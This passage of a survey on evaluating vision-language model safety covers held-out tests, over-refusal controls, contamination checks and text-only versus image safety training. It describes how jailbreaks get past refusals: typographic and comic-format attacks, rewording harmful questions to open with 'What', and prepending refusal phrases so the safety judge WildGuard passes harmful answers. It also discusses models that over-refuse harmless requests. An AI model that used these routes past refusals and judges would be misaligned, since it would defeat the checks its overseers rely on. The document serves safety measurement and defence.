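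How new a domain is to a model depends on its training data. A version trained only on VLSU's requests refused 82.9% of the Asimov-2.0 location requests, more than the version trained on both domains. A version trained only on stereotype questions refused 25.6%. Asimov-2.0 was held out for both single-domain versions, but injuring someone with a machine is closer to VLSU's direct harms than to a stereotype. The number of training refusals is unlikely to explain much of the 57-point gap, since the two versions had 70 and 50.

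The researchers call MOSSBench and PointArena "held-out benchmarks," which means that they were absent from training but doesn't show how different they are from the training data. FigStep is a held-out benchmark for a model trained on VLGuard, but the model can still get a perfect score on it by refusing too much.

| What researchers held out | Example | What stayed familiar | What a good result supports |
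|---|---|---|---|
| Split | VLSU | Source, topics, style of request, answer form | Refusal of new items of the same kind |
| Dataset | BBQ-V | Topic, style of question, answer form | Refusal beyond one collection of images and questions |
| Domain | Asimov-2.0 | Answer form, model that wrote the requests | Refusal of some new kinds of harm |
| Answer form | Location requests after text-only safety training | Topics, style of request | Refusal in more than one answer form |

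Training data can differ from a benchmark in domain and still share its answer form. The model that refused 68.9% of location requests in a new domain had trained on 100 location refusals. When the safety data was only in text form, both the domain and the answer form were new, and the model refused 3.0% of the requests.

The Asimov-2.0 results also lack a harmless control, so some of the gain could come from excessive caution about robots and machines. A general reluctance to mark things can't explain much of it, because the model refused only 3.7% of harmless VLSU location requests and its PointArena score was nearly unchanged at 65.4%.

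### Leaving out one kind of harm

Li and colleagues ran a similar test for kinds of harm with PRISM, which trains a model to reason about a request in stages. They divided the training data into items with harmful text, items with a harmful image, and items whose text and image are harmful only in combination. They then repeated the supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2-VL, leaving out one kind each time. The table gives the attack success rates (ASR) in percent. The first two columns use a small version of JailBreakV-28K, and MIS is Ding and colleagues' two-image test.

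| Training data | Text jailbreaks | Image attack formats | MIS-Easy | MIS-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 14.36 | 22.36 | 71.57 | 78.02 |
| All three kinds | 2.05 | 1.17 | 19.33 | 35.94 |
| Without harmful text | 10.10 | 3.18 | 33.12 | 39.75 |
| Without harmful images | 3.07 | 13.52 | 53.10 | 41.19 |
| Without harmful combinations | 6.67 | 9.41 | 22.13 | 55.25 |

Without the combination items, supervised training gave an ASR of 55.25% on MIS-Hard, about 19 points higher than the 35.94% from the same training with all three kinds of data. The finished PRISM model had an ASR of 11.29%, but it had also gone through preference training, so comparing 55.25% with that figure would more than double the apparent importance of the combination items.

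Removing one type of training item generally hurt results most on the test that most resembled it. Text jailbreaks worked best after training without harmful text, and the image formats worked best after training without harmful images. Results on MIS-Hard, where the harm depends on connecting text and images, were worst after training without the combination items. MIS-Easy fits this pattern less well, since removing harmful images hurt results there far more than removing combinations did.

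Still, some of the protection carried over. Training without combination items lowered ASR to 55.25%, 23 points below the original model's, which is a little over half of the 42-point improvement from training with them. The size of the effect is uncertain. Combination items were the largest group in the original pool, about 3,000 of 7,000, so removing them probably also removed more refusals than removing any other group would have. The comparison also includes no harmless requests, so it can't show whether the model became more likely to refuse in general.

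Other models also have trouble when an image and a text are harmful only in combination. Palaskar and colleagues asked models to classify VLSU items as safe, borderline or unsafe. Accuracy was around 90% when the image and the text were each unsafe, but only about 20% to 55% when they were safe separately and unsafe together. In 34% of the errors on these combinations, the model had rated the image and the text correctly on their own. Training on openly harmful pictures would probably help little with such items, because they contain no harmful picture.

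### Harmless text in an attack's format

Neither set of ablations tests whether models overfit to FigStep's layout. A harmless request in the same layout would serve as a control, because a model that understands what it reads should answer it.

*DREAM* (2025), a paper on safety training, describes FigStep-benign, a set of harmless requests in the FigStep layout. Its makers had GPT-4o turn 50 FigStep requests into harmless ones, checked the results by hand and rendered them in the original layout. Because each item closely resembles a benchmark item, a refusal could come from memorization as well as from the layout. Fifty items also give only a rough estimate of the refusal rate. If a model refused five of them, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%.

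*SelfGuard* (2026) used a larger control to test a detector, a system that flags jailbreak attempts before a model answers. In one test, the harmless items were ordinary requests with natural images, so a detector could have done well by flagging any image that contained text. In another, the harmless items were XSTest prompts in FigStep-style images, with the same distortions as the harmful ones. The detector still separated harmful from harmless, which is good evidence that it wasn't relying on the typography. The same two tests would work for a model fine-tuned to refuse.

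Some models seem to become more cautious when an image contains text. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on attacks that use comics, tested 100 harmless prompts in several formats and found the most refusals for plain-text images and text over random pictures. Harmful prompts had an attack success rate (ASR) of 14.5% against Gemini 2.5 Flash when typed, and between 3.0% and 5.5% in three simple image formats. The ASR was 90.0% with comic templates, on a measure that combines several templates. Testing only the simple formats would make the model look safer with images than without them.

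Tests that render only harmful text can't reveal this kind of caution. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) gave ten models images of harmful text with a neutral prompt and measured refusal rates between 61.7% and 100%. The paper attributes these refusals to the models reading the text and recognizing the harm. This is plausible, but a model that tends to refuse any text in an image would get the same score. The same problem affects *MMJailBench*, which compared typed and rendered versions of the same harmful requests on 16 models. Rendering did not consistently raise the attack success rate, perhaps because newer models understand the images better or because they are more likely to refuse text in images.

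### Separating recognition from caution

In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank picture, the simplest image format, to 655 harmful and 1,319 harmless requests from OR-Bench, none of which mention an image. The models they tested included two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that Zong and colleagues had released, one trained with VLGuard in its data and one without.

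The blank image lowered refusal of harmless requests from 20.9% to 4.8% in the version without VLGuard and raised it from 56.8% to 71.9% in the version with VLGuard. An ordinary photograph had much the same effect as the blank image, while a long passage of neutral text had little. This suggests that training on VLGuard made the model more likely to refuse whenever an image is present, though training isn't the only possible cause. The blank image clearly made refusal more likely in 10 of the 22 model settings tested and less likely in 7, and most of these models have no known connection to VLGuard.

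To separate recognition from caution, the researchers used a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z converts each share into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A higher d′ means that the model better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. If a model only becomes more likely to refuse both kinds of request, H and F both rise and d′ stays about the same.

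The table applies this formula to published refusal rates. The LLaVA row compares versions with and without VLGuard, and the other rows compare models before and after Shayegani and colleagues fine-tuned them on both forms.

| Test and model | Harmful refused (%) | Harmless refused (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench with a blank image, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 29.3 → 95.4 | 4.8 → 71.9 | 1.1 → 1.1 |
| MOSSBench, text answers, Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8 → 85.2 | 15.3 → 24.7 | 1.7 → 1.7 |
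| MOSSBench, text answers, VisionReasoner-7B | 48.0 → 80.3 | 2.3 → 13.0 | 1.9 → 2.0 |
| VLSU, locations, Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.7 → 96.5 | 1.0 → 3.7 | 1.0 → 3.6 |

Fine-tuning on VLGuard made LLaVA refuse more than three times as many of the harmful requests in OR-Bench, but the model was no better at telling them from harmless ones. OR-Bench contains only text, so it would not show any improvement in judging images. On XSTest, which is also text-only, Zong and colleagues' results for LLaVA fine-tuned on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples imply that d′, a measure of how well the model separates harmful from harmless requests, rose from 2.0 to 2.4. The ordinary data may therefore have helped.

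Among Shayegani and colleagues' models, Qwen3-VL-8B became much better at distinguishing harmful from harmless location requests on VLSU. However, VLSU is a held-out split, and the model may have learned how Gemini words the two kinds of request. On MOSSBench, which another team built, nearly all the additional refusals came from greater caution. Testing on harmless Asimov-2.0 requests would show whether the 64-point gain in that domain came from better discrimination or greater caution.

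## Rewording and re-rendering known test items

Outsiders rarely control the training data, so they can seldom test a model by leaving a format out of training. They can still reword or re-render the requests in a public benchmark and check whether the model still refuses. If the attack success rate (ASR) jumps, the refusals probably depended on something in the original items. In the best-documented case, they depended on the first word of the question. The model had learned that cue from VLGuard's training split, not from any test item.

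### How the checks work

A paraphrase check rewords a harmful request without changing its meaning. A re-rendering check keeps the request but alters or replaces the image. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) makes three new versions of each image with the same main objects, layout and safety-relevant content, then reruns the test with the dialogue unchanged, so any shift in results beyond chance comes from the image. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) makes five altered versions of each image and pairs every harmful instruction with a harmless one, so the alterations also test over-refusal. Unlike in Park and colleagues' method, these changes don't alter the correct response.

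Each request now has two results, one before the change and one after. Let b be the number of requests that the model handles safely at first and harmfully after the change, c the number that go the other way, and n the total. Then

change in ASR = (b − c) / n

If one model has b = 40 and c = 35 on a 500-item benchmark, and another has b = 5 and c = 0, the ASR rises by one point for both. But the first model changed its behavior on 75 requests and the second on only 5. Comparing averages would hide this difference.

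*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* uses this item-by-item comparison to judge the rewording itself. It defines two properties:

fidelity = 1 − H(R(M, D), R(M, D′))

resistance = 1 − H(R(M, D′), R(M\*, D′))

R is the list of a model's right and wrong results, and H is the share of questions on which two such lists differ. D is the original benchmark and D′ is the reworded one. M is a clean model and M\* is the same model after training on D. High fidelity means rewording doesn't change which questions a clean model gets right. High resistance means training on the original items doesn't affect results on the reworded ones.

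Researchers tested 20 ways of updating five text benchmarks on ten models and found none that consistently did well on both fidelity and resistance to contamination. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, replacing words with synonyms had a fidelity of 0.935, but its resistance after heavy contamination was 0.859, barely above the 0.852 for no rewording. Writing new analytical questions about the same concepts raised resistance to 0.964 but cut fidelity to 0.666. These benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, but the problem probably applies to refusals too. A model that still refuses a request after a few synonym swaps may have loosely memorized the original.

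### Opening words in VLGuard

In *Safety Mirage*, the main study of reworded safety items, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) counted the words that open the questions in VLGuard's training set. "What" opened more than 80% of the harmless questions, which have ordinary answers. "Share" appeared only in harmful questions, which have refusals. A model can therefore predict many of the training answers from the first word alone.

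To see whether this had happened, the researchers tested a LLaVA-1.5-7B model, trained with VLGuard mixed into its data, on VLGuard's harmful test questions reworded to open with "What". One rewording raised the model's ASR from 0.23% to 24.66%. (The paper's text gives 29% for one rewording, but the lower figure comes with a full breakdown of responses.) After one rewording, four differently trained versions of the model had ASRs between 20.81% and 39.59%. Paraphrases without "What" had little effect.

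The shortcut also made the tuned model refuse harmless questions. When Chen and colleagues reworded such questions to open with "Share", the model's refusal rate rose from 4.48% to 91.76%. The rewording did not change the untuned model's refusal rate, which stayed at 0.36%.

Further tests point to the opening word as the cause. Hiding "What" from the tuned model made a refusal more likely, and hiding "Share" made one less likely. Adding noise, blur or color changes to the images made almost no difference. The ASR stayed at or below 0.45% with the original questions, and near 54% with the reworded ones when the attacker had three tries. Someone who made only these mild image changes, without rewording the questions, would have concluded that the model's refusals were robust.

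A model trained on SPA-VL also learned a shortcut, which linked the opening word "what" to refusal. Most SPA-VL questions open with "what", including many that are answered with refusals. Rewording harmless questions to open with "what" raised this model's refusal rate from about 39% to nearly 79%, whereas the VLGuard model tended to comply after the same word. Because the word's effect depends on the training set, a tester has to look at the training questions to know which rewordings to try.

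### Comparison with the untuned model

Some of the increase in ASR might have occurred because the reworded questions are easier to answer, regardless of safety training. If so, the untuned model's ASR should also rise, and it did, but by much less. The table gives the responses to VLGuard's harmful questions, in percent.

| Response | Untuned, original | Untuned, reworded once | Tuned, original | Tuned, reworded once |
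|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (ASR) | 64.25 | 74.43 | 0.23 | 24.66 |
| Irrelevant | 30.09 | 21.95 | 0.00 | 5.20 |
| Refusal | 5.66 | 3.62 | 99.77 | 70.14 |

The tuned model's ASR rose by 24.43 percentage points and the untuned model's by 10.18, a difference of 14.25 points. Even if the four rates were statistically independent, the standard error of this difference would be only about 3.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

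Subtracting percentage points assumes that rewording should add about as much to an ASR near zero as to one near 64%. That is doubtful, because a model that refuses almost everything may need a much bigger push before it answers. A common alternative is to compare log-odds:

log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Rewording raised the tuned model's log-odds of a harmful answer from −6.1 to −1.1 and the untuned model's from 0.6 to 1.1. This multiplied the odds by about 144 for the tuned model and 1.6 for the untuned one. If the tuned model's odds had also grown by a factor of 1.6, its attack success rate (ASR) would have reached only 0.37%.

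Log-odds can change a lot with just a few items when the ASR is near zero. VLGuard has 442 harmful test images, so an ASR of 0.23% is a single success. With two successes the rise would have been 4.3 instead of 5.0, and with none it would have been infinite. A model with one success in 442 could plausibly have a true ASR as high as 1.3%, which would reduce the rise to about 3.2. That is still far more than 0.5, so both scales support the same conclusion.

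About 8 points of the untuned model's 10-point rise in ASR came from fewer irrelevant answers, and only 2 from fewer refusals. Rewording seems to have made the questions easier for it to answer relevantly. The tuned model's refusals fell by almost 30 points. The untuned model is an imperfect control for this drop, though, because it refused too few questions before rewording for its refusals to fall much.

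Chen and colleagues also report an ASR of 54.98% for the tuned model, but this counts a success if any of three rewordings worked. It isn't comparable with the 0.23% from one try at the original question. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 24.66% and K = 3, this gives about 57%, so two more tries alone would produce roughly the same jump from 24.66% to 54.98%. A fair baseline would be to ask the original question three times, but the researchers don't report that result.

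Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this mistake in published comparisons of text attacks. One comparison set an ASR of 89%, based on the best of 392 responses, against an ASR of 31%, based on a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with highly random sampling, the ASR was 83% without any attack.

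### A learned shortcut, not memorized test items

The tuned model's ASR rose sharply after rewording, even though it had trained on VLGuard's training split and not on its test split. The rise looks like memorization of test items, and Dekoninck and colleagues, who define contamination by its effect, would put a gap on reworded items in their worst category. That label would be misleading here, because a search of the training data for leaked questions would find nothing to remove.

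The results also fit a shortcut better than memorization. Only paraphrases with the right opening word weakened the model's refusals, whereas any paraphrase should have done so if the model had memorized the exact test questions. Memorizing harmful questions also can't explain why the model began refusing harmless ones. The shortcut affected benchmarks outside VLGuard too. With three rewordings, the tuned model's ASR rose from 0.60% to 48.81% on MM-SafetyBench and from zero to 20% on FigStep. Both results again compare three tries with one, and the FigStep percentages suggest a sample of 50 items, so 20% is probably ten successes.

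VLGuard's test questions are worded like its training questions, so a near-zero ASR on them can be accurate and still give little evidence of how a model responds to harmful questions that someone else wrote.

### Unlearning as a remedy

Chen and colleagues propose machine unlearning, which tries to remove a model's ability to produce certain outputs. Their training does not pair harmful questions with refusals, so the model has no refusal labels to associate with a question's opening word. They tested two versions, representation misdirection (RMU) and negative preference optimization (NPO). RMU pushes the model's internal representation of harmful examples toward a random vector. NPO uses harmful examples as negative examples and moves the model away from its original behavior on them. Both methods also train on harmless data to preserve ordinary abilities.

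After one rewording, the attack success rate rose from 1.29% to 5.06% with the unlearning method RMU and from 2.49% to 6.99% with another, NPO. When harmless questions were reworded to open with "Share", models refused 7.56% of them with RMU and 11.69% with NPO, compared with 91.76% after ordinary safety fine-tuning. Accuracy on four general image-question benchmarks fell by at most 1.8 points.

The drawback is how the models avoid harm. On the original harmful questions, the RMU model refused 4.75% and gave irrelevant answers to 93.96%. Someone who asks that model for something harmful therefore usually gets unrelated text, with no sign that it has declined. The NPO model refused 51.09% and gave irrelevant answers to 46.42%.

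The unlearned models are also useful as controls because their ASR starts near zero, like the ordinary tuned model's. One rewording raised their ASR by about 4 points, compared with 24 for the tuned model. Whether they were more sensitive to rewording than the untuned model depends on the scale. Their ASR rose less than the untuned model's in points (about 4 compared with 10) but more in log-odds (1.4 and 1.1 compared with 0.5).

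### Automatic changes to text and images

*SDEval* applies many more kinds of change and automates them. Its text changes replace up to five words, paraphrase the sentence, add a description, introduce typos, mix languages, or insert an instruction to answer step by step. Its image changes include padding, flipping, recoloring, inserting objects or text, changing the style, and generating a new picture from a caption. Its combined changes carry an alteration from the text into the image or from the image into the text, and include two known attacks, FigStep and HADES, which move harmful words into the image. A validator checks that each new item keeps the original meaning.

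The main experiments used only word replacement and FigStep because they had strong effects. The researchers tested 17 models on two benchmarks, MLLMGuard and VLSBench. MLLMGuard covers privacy, bias, toxicity, truthfulness and legality. Its metrics are attack success degree (lower is safer) and perfect answer rate, the share of answers that are both safe and responsible. VLSBench avoids visual leakage and counts a response as safe if the model refuses or gives a warning. The table shows scores for four of the models before and after the changes, in percent.

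| Model | MLLMGuard, attack success degree | MLLMGuard, perfect answers | VLSBench, refusals | VLSBench, warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.22 → 32.78 | 40.38 → 24.71 | 53.01 → 48.33 | 10.22 → 4.51 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23.49 → 25.42 | 56.37 → 51.89 | 11.83 → 18.83 | 35.52 → 25.44 |
| InternVL3-78B | 30.04 → 39.34 | 39.04 → 21.40 | 2.23 → 1.08 | 11.56 → 7.44 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.73 → 45.11 | 18.80 → 14.65 | 0.00 → 0.09 | 6.60 → 3.21 |

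All 17 models did worse on both MLLMGuard measures, and their total safety rates on VLSBench fell by 0.35 to 8.21 points. GPT-4o's original refusals and warnings add up to 63.23%, not the reported 58.50%, so its drop may be closer to 10 points than the reported 6. The researchers take the drops as a sign that benchmark data leaked into training and that models may have memorized safe answers.

The results don't establish contamination, and some suggest another explanation. LLaVA-1.5's scores also fell, even though it came out in 2023, before either benchmark, and so can't have trained on their finished items. GPT-4o's perfect answer rate fell more than LLaVA-1.5's in both percentage points and log-odds. That is compatible with contamination, but it would also be expected if GPT-4o reads text in images better, which would make FigStep more effective against it.

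On VLSBench, 10 of the 17 models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, refused slightly or considerably more often on the changed items. This is also a problem for the memorization account, because if models had memorized refusals to the original items, changing them should have reduced refusals. Most of the drop in safety came from fewer warnings. Writing a suitable warning may be harder when the model has to work out the question from an image.

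In trials of single changes on InternVL-Chat-V1.5, paraphrasing the request lowered the perfect answer rate by 14.12 points. Telling the model to answer step by step lowered it by 9.23 points, even though the original request was still there word for word, so at least some of the drop from paraphrasing could come from general sensitivity to how a prompt looks. Simple padding, flipping and recoloring lowered the rate by 3.73 points, while a newly generated image lowered it by 14.05. This difference could arise because the model no longer sees a picture it memorized, or because the generated picture leaves out a detail.

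### Other reasons for a change in score

The most obvious alternative explanation is that the changes make items harder to understand. *SDEval* applied its changes to two general-ability benchmarks, and every model lost accuracy on both, by as much as 7 points. Those benchmarks may have leaked too, but greater difficulty is the simpler explanation. A model that misunderstands a harmful request may miss the danger, or it may fail to give a useful harmful answer, so greater difficulty can raise or lower the ASR.

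Models can also respond differently to the same words when they are shown as an image. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) found that presenting harmful requests as images instead of typed text raised the ASR by 6.99 points on average. Their main experiments gave models a passage that contradicted the models' existing beliefs, either as text or as an image of the text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much more likely to follow the image, while the LLaVA models were more likely to follow the typed passage. A control model from another family may therefore respond to re-rendering quite differently from the model being tested, even if neither has seen the benchmark.

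Rewording can also change what a request asks for. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* cites a question about the voting age whose original answer became wrong when "in the United States" was added. A reworded harmful request may no longer be harmful, in which case the model is right to answer. The effect on measured results could be large. In the text-only study *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026), removing openly harmful wording from AdvBench raised the mean ASR of ten models from 3.86% to 87.54%, but some of the rewritten requests were set in fictional worlds, where an answer may be less useful for real harm.

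This objection also applies to *Safety Mirage*. Rewording a harmful demand to open with "What" could turn it into a milder request for information, and Chen and colleagues don't report having people check for this. Their judge wouldn't have caught it, because it was instructed to assess whether an answer was relevant, clear and detailed, not whether it was harmful. The comparison with the untuned model doesn't rule out this problem, since that model tends to answer both harmful and harmless questions. The results on harmless questions are more reliable, because a harmless question that opens with "Share" is still harmless. It is therefore quite certain that the shortcut exists, but less certain that 24.66% correctly measures its effect on harmful requests.

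Finally, the judge may make more mistakes on one version of the items. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true ASR, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge marks as harmful, and FPR is the share of safe answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. Suppose the true ASR is 5% before and after rewording, and the judge always catches 90% of harmful answers. If it wrongly flags 2% of safe answers to the original questions but 10% of those to the reworded ones, the measured ASR rises from 6.4% to 14%. The model hasn't changed its behavior at all. Equal overall accuracy doesn't prevent this. In one of their examples, a judge is 80% accurate on each of two systems with a true ASR of 50%, but it gives one an ASR of 60% and the other 46%.

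Judges can learn shortcuts much like the one in VLGuard. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined the training data of WildGuard, a model that labels responses as harmful or not. None of the 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts was labeled harmful. The researchers then added refusal phrases to the start of otherwise unchanged harmful responses. For 37.72% of the responses, at least one of three phrases changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless, compared with 0.71% for three phrases that weren't refusals. Two judges trained on more varied safe answers changed their verdicts in about 5% of cases. A safety-tuned model that apologizes and then complies could therefore look safer than it is, and rewording test items might change how often it apologizes.

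### A protocol for rewording and re-rendering

The biggest gap in both studies is that neither applied the same changes to new harmful requests. If a tester wrote new requests in the benchmark's style, reworded them in the same way, and also tested clean reference models, the explanations would predict different results.

| What drives the change | Benchmark items after rewording | New requests after rewording | Clean reference models |
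|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the model recognizes the harm | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Memorized wording of test items | ASR rises | Little change | Little change |
| A learned cue, such as an opening word | ASR rises | ASR rises by a similar amount | Little change |
| Difficulty, lost meaning or judge error | ASR shifts | ASR shifts | ASR shifts |

The second row is the one that indicates item contamination. A sound test would go roughly as follows:

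1. Before testing, decide on the items, the types of change, the judge and the number of tries. Use one try per version as the main measure, and give every version the same number of tries.
2. Make several rewordings of each request, some of which keep a suspected cue and some of which remove it. Change the text and the image separately before combining them, and leave known attacks such as FigStep for a separate test.
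3. Have people who don't know the model's responses check that each new version asks for the same harmful thing and is about as easy to understand. Drop the whole pair if it fails.
4. Make the same changes to harmless requests, to detect both over-refusal and cues that trigger refusal.
5. Have people label a sample of responses for each model and each version of the items, and estimate the judge's errors separately for each group.
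6. Report b and c for each comparison, along with the change in points and in log-odds. When estimating uncertainty, keep all versions of a request together, since they are not independent.

The choice of reference models can partly solve the problem of scale. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 reference models to correct for difficulty, and estimated uncertainty by resampling both the models and the items. In trials on deliberately contaminated text models, the method detected 89% of those that depended on the exact wording. For refusals, the reference set should include safe models trained on unrelated data. If these models start with an ASR near zero and stay below 2% after rewording, a jump to 25% in the tested model is suspicious on any scale.

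A few hundred requests are enough to detect a moderate effect. With 500 requests, if 50 responses change from safe to harmful and 20 change from harmful to safe, the ASR rises by 6 points, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. Smaller leaks are harder to detect because rewording would affect results only on the leaked items. If 10% of a benchmark had leaked and rewording eliminated half of the refusals on those items, the overall ASR would rise by 5 points.

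A model may also have learned the substance of a leaked request well enough to refuse it in any wording and with any picture. Even careful rewording and re-rendering would not detect that leak.

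## Text-only tests and the safety inherited from the text backbone

If a model still refuses a benchmark request after testers change its wording and image, the refusal may not come from training on the benchmark. According to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), vision-language models typically inherit their safety from the text backbone, with little dedicated multimodal training on top. Researchers estimate how much of this safety remains by comparing the backbone with the finished model, but test items seen in training distort the estimate. Text safety data alone can also make a model do well on image requests, even if its developer never trained it on a benchmark image.

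### Estimating how much safety carries over

The simplest estimate is a ratio:

retention = (vision-language model's refusal rate on image requests) / (backbone's refusal rate on the same requests as text)

In an illustrative case, the backbone refuses 95% of harmful text requests. The vision-language model built on it refuses 70% of a public benchmark's image items but only 45% of fresh ones. Dividing by the backbone's refusal rate gives an apparent retention of 74% (70/95) on the public set and 47% (45/95) on the fresh set. Someone who tested only the public items would overestimate how much of the backbone's refusal behavior the model keeps on unfamiliar requests.

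This assumes that the backbone refuses 95% of both sets. If its safety data included the public questions as text, the backbone might refuse only 80% of the fresh ones, and retention on those would be 45/80, or 56%. Contamination of the backbone lowers apparent retention on the public set, while contamination of the vision-language model raises it, so the two errors can partly cancel. Testers therefore need to run both models on both sets.

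The ratio also counts refusals that a model learned later from images, which aren't inherited. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) mixed VLGuard into the visual training of a Llama 2 chat model. The resulting model had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 3.1% on image benchmarks and 44.8% on text benchmarks. It had lost much of its text safety, so its refusals of image requests must come mostly from VLGuard.

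Visual training can weaken the safety inherited from the text backbone even without harmful images. After Lee and colleagues removed unsafe examples from the visual training data, training still raised the Llama 2 model's attack success rate (ASR) on text benchmarks from 10.4% to 54.4%. Its refusal rate on harmless XSTest questions also fell from 68.0% to 19.6%, so part of the change was a general loss of caution.

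Zong and colleagues made a similar comparison with identical text and no images. LLaVA-v1.5-7B kept 97% of its backbone's refusal rate on AdvBench (93.55% against 96.72%) but 81% on XSTest's unsafe questions (73.5% against 90.5%). It also refused fewer of XSTest's harmless questions (8.8% against 26.0%). The XSTest rates give a d′ of about 2.0 for both models, so LLaVA could tell harmful requests from harmless ones as well as its backbone could and was only less reluctant to answer, which the 81% figure doesn't show.

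The second part of the loss comes from moving the harm into an image. In *MMAligner*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 972 MM-SafetyBench requests, first as text and then in the image version. Average refusal fell by 31.61 percentage points across four open models, by 26.02 for GPT-5.4-mini and by 22.12 for Gemini-3-Flash. Weaker requests in the image versions probably don't explain the drop. Two AI judges found the same intent in 97% and 98% of the unsafe pairs, and when the open models failed to refuse, at least 83% of their answers engaged with the harmful request. But these are public items from 2023, and if a developer had trained on the image versions, the drop on new requests would be larger than measured.

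Attaching an image can change the result, whatever the image shows. In the blank-image study by Zhang and colleagues, adding a white picture to harmful typed requests lowered the refusal rate from 93.9% to 69.6% in MiMo-VL-7B-RL and from 61.8% to 29.3% in the LLaVA-1.5 version without VLGuard. The models retained 74% and 47% of their original refusal rates, the same figures as in the invented example, but here the typed request was identical both times and contamination played no part. For MiMo-VL, a long passage of neutral text had nearly as strong an effect, so the length of the input may matter more than the picture. A comparison of typed requests with image requests should include typed requests with a blank image as a third condition.

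### Visual leakage

All these comparisons assume that the image version of a request really puts the harm in the image. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, argue that many benchmarks don't, because of visual leakage. In their formal definition, a judge J looks at the text T and image I of an unsafe item, and the item leaks if

J(T, I) = J(T) = unsafe

So if the judge reaches the same verdict without the picture, a model could refuse the item without looking at it.

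Hu and colleagues ran this check on four datasets: FigStep's SafeBench, the original questions in a small version of JailBreakV-28K, the image portion of HarmBench, and VLSafe, which pairs harmful prompts with ordinary photographs. The table shows the percentage of items that each judge called unsafe as an image-text pair, and the percentage that it called unsafe both as a pair and from the text alone.

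| Dataset | Llama Guard 3 Vision, pair | Also from text alone | GPT-4o, pair | Also from text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 54.80 | 54.40 | 75.15 | 70.20 |
| JailBreakV-28K | 65.36 | 65.00 | 89.64 | 86.07 |
| HarmBench, images | 30.91 | 30.00 | 56.36 | 52.00 |
| VLSafe | 91.35 | 91.08 | 99.55 | 99.55 |

With Llama Guard 3 Vision, every gap is under one percentage point, so the text alone revealed nearly all the pairs that the judge considered harmful. This is limited evidence of leakage, because a judge that ignores images would produce a gap of zero on any dataset. When Hu and colleagues later had the same judge assess 100 unsafe responses to requests whose harm was in the image, it flagged only 5 as unsafe. GPT-4o is much better at detecting such responses, and its gaps are larger, up to 4.95 points. Even so, the text alone revealed at least 92% of the pairs that GPT-4o flagged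 in each dataset, so there is leakage in all four.

FigStep uses the same text prompt with every image, so a judge given only the text would receive 500 identical inputs and should flag all of them or none. In the SafeBench row, Llama Guard flagged 54.40%, so the text must have varied from item to item. It was probably the original harmful question, since one of the paper's examples is a SafeBench image whose accompanying text repeats the typographic request. The row therefore shows that SafeBench leaks when someone pairs its images with its questions, not that FigStep leaks as Gong and colleagues designed it.

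### Text-only safety training

If the text alone reveals the harm, safety training without images should work almost as well as training with them. Hu and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-v1.5-7B. For text-only fine-tuning, they took 2,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests from the text dataset SafeRLHF and had Llama 3 8B write safe answers to the harmful ones. For multimodal fine-tuning, they used the released VLGuard model. They also compared two versions trained on preference data from SPA-VL, one with the images and one without.

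VLSBench is a set of 2,241 image-text pairs built to show what happens without leakage. GPT-4o reworded harmful requests about dangerous objects and scenes so that the text sounded harmless and only the picture revealed the risk. For example, a question about preparing a gun became one about maintaining a "mechanical device". About 63% of the images came from Stable Diffusion and the rest from existing datasets. GPT-4o and human reviewers then removed pairs whose image and text didn't match or that weren't harmful.

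The table gives safety rates for LLaVA-v1.5-7B in percent (refusals plus warnings for VLSBench), so higher is safer.

| Safety training | SafeBench | MM-SafetyBench | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.61 | 32.82 | 6.60 |
| SafeRLHF, text only | 96.40 | 62.45 | 13.99 |
| VLGuard, images and text | 99.20 | 87.53 | 21.26 |
| SPA-VL preferences without images | 90.60 | not reported | 13.99 |
| SPA-VL preferences with images | 96.60 | 68.63 | 27.01 |

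(The paper gives 66.45 as the MM-SafetyBench average for text-only fine-tuning, but the four results behind it average 62.45.)

On SafeBench, text-only fine-tuning came within three points of multimodal fine-tuning. On VLSBench both models did badly, but the one trained with images did better. The two SPA-VL versions make a cleaner comparison because they share the same questions and answers and differ only in the images. Adding the images gained 6 points on SafeBench and 13 on VLSBench, where it nearly doubled the safety rate.

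The text-tuned model's SafeBench result doesn't come from refusing every request with an image, since the model refused only 5.30% of the VLSBench requests, all of which included images. It may still refuse too many harmless requests that contain alarming words, but Hu and colleagues didn't measure this. They did find that textual unlearning, another text-only method, reached 99.80% on SafeBench but scored zero on two general benchmarks, where the model produced repetitive output. The safety judge evidently counted such output as safe.

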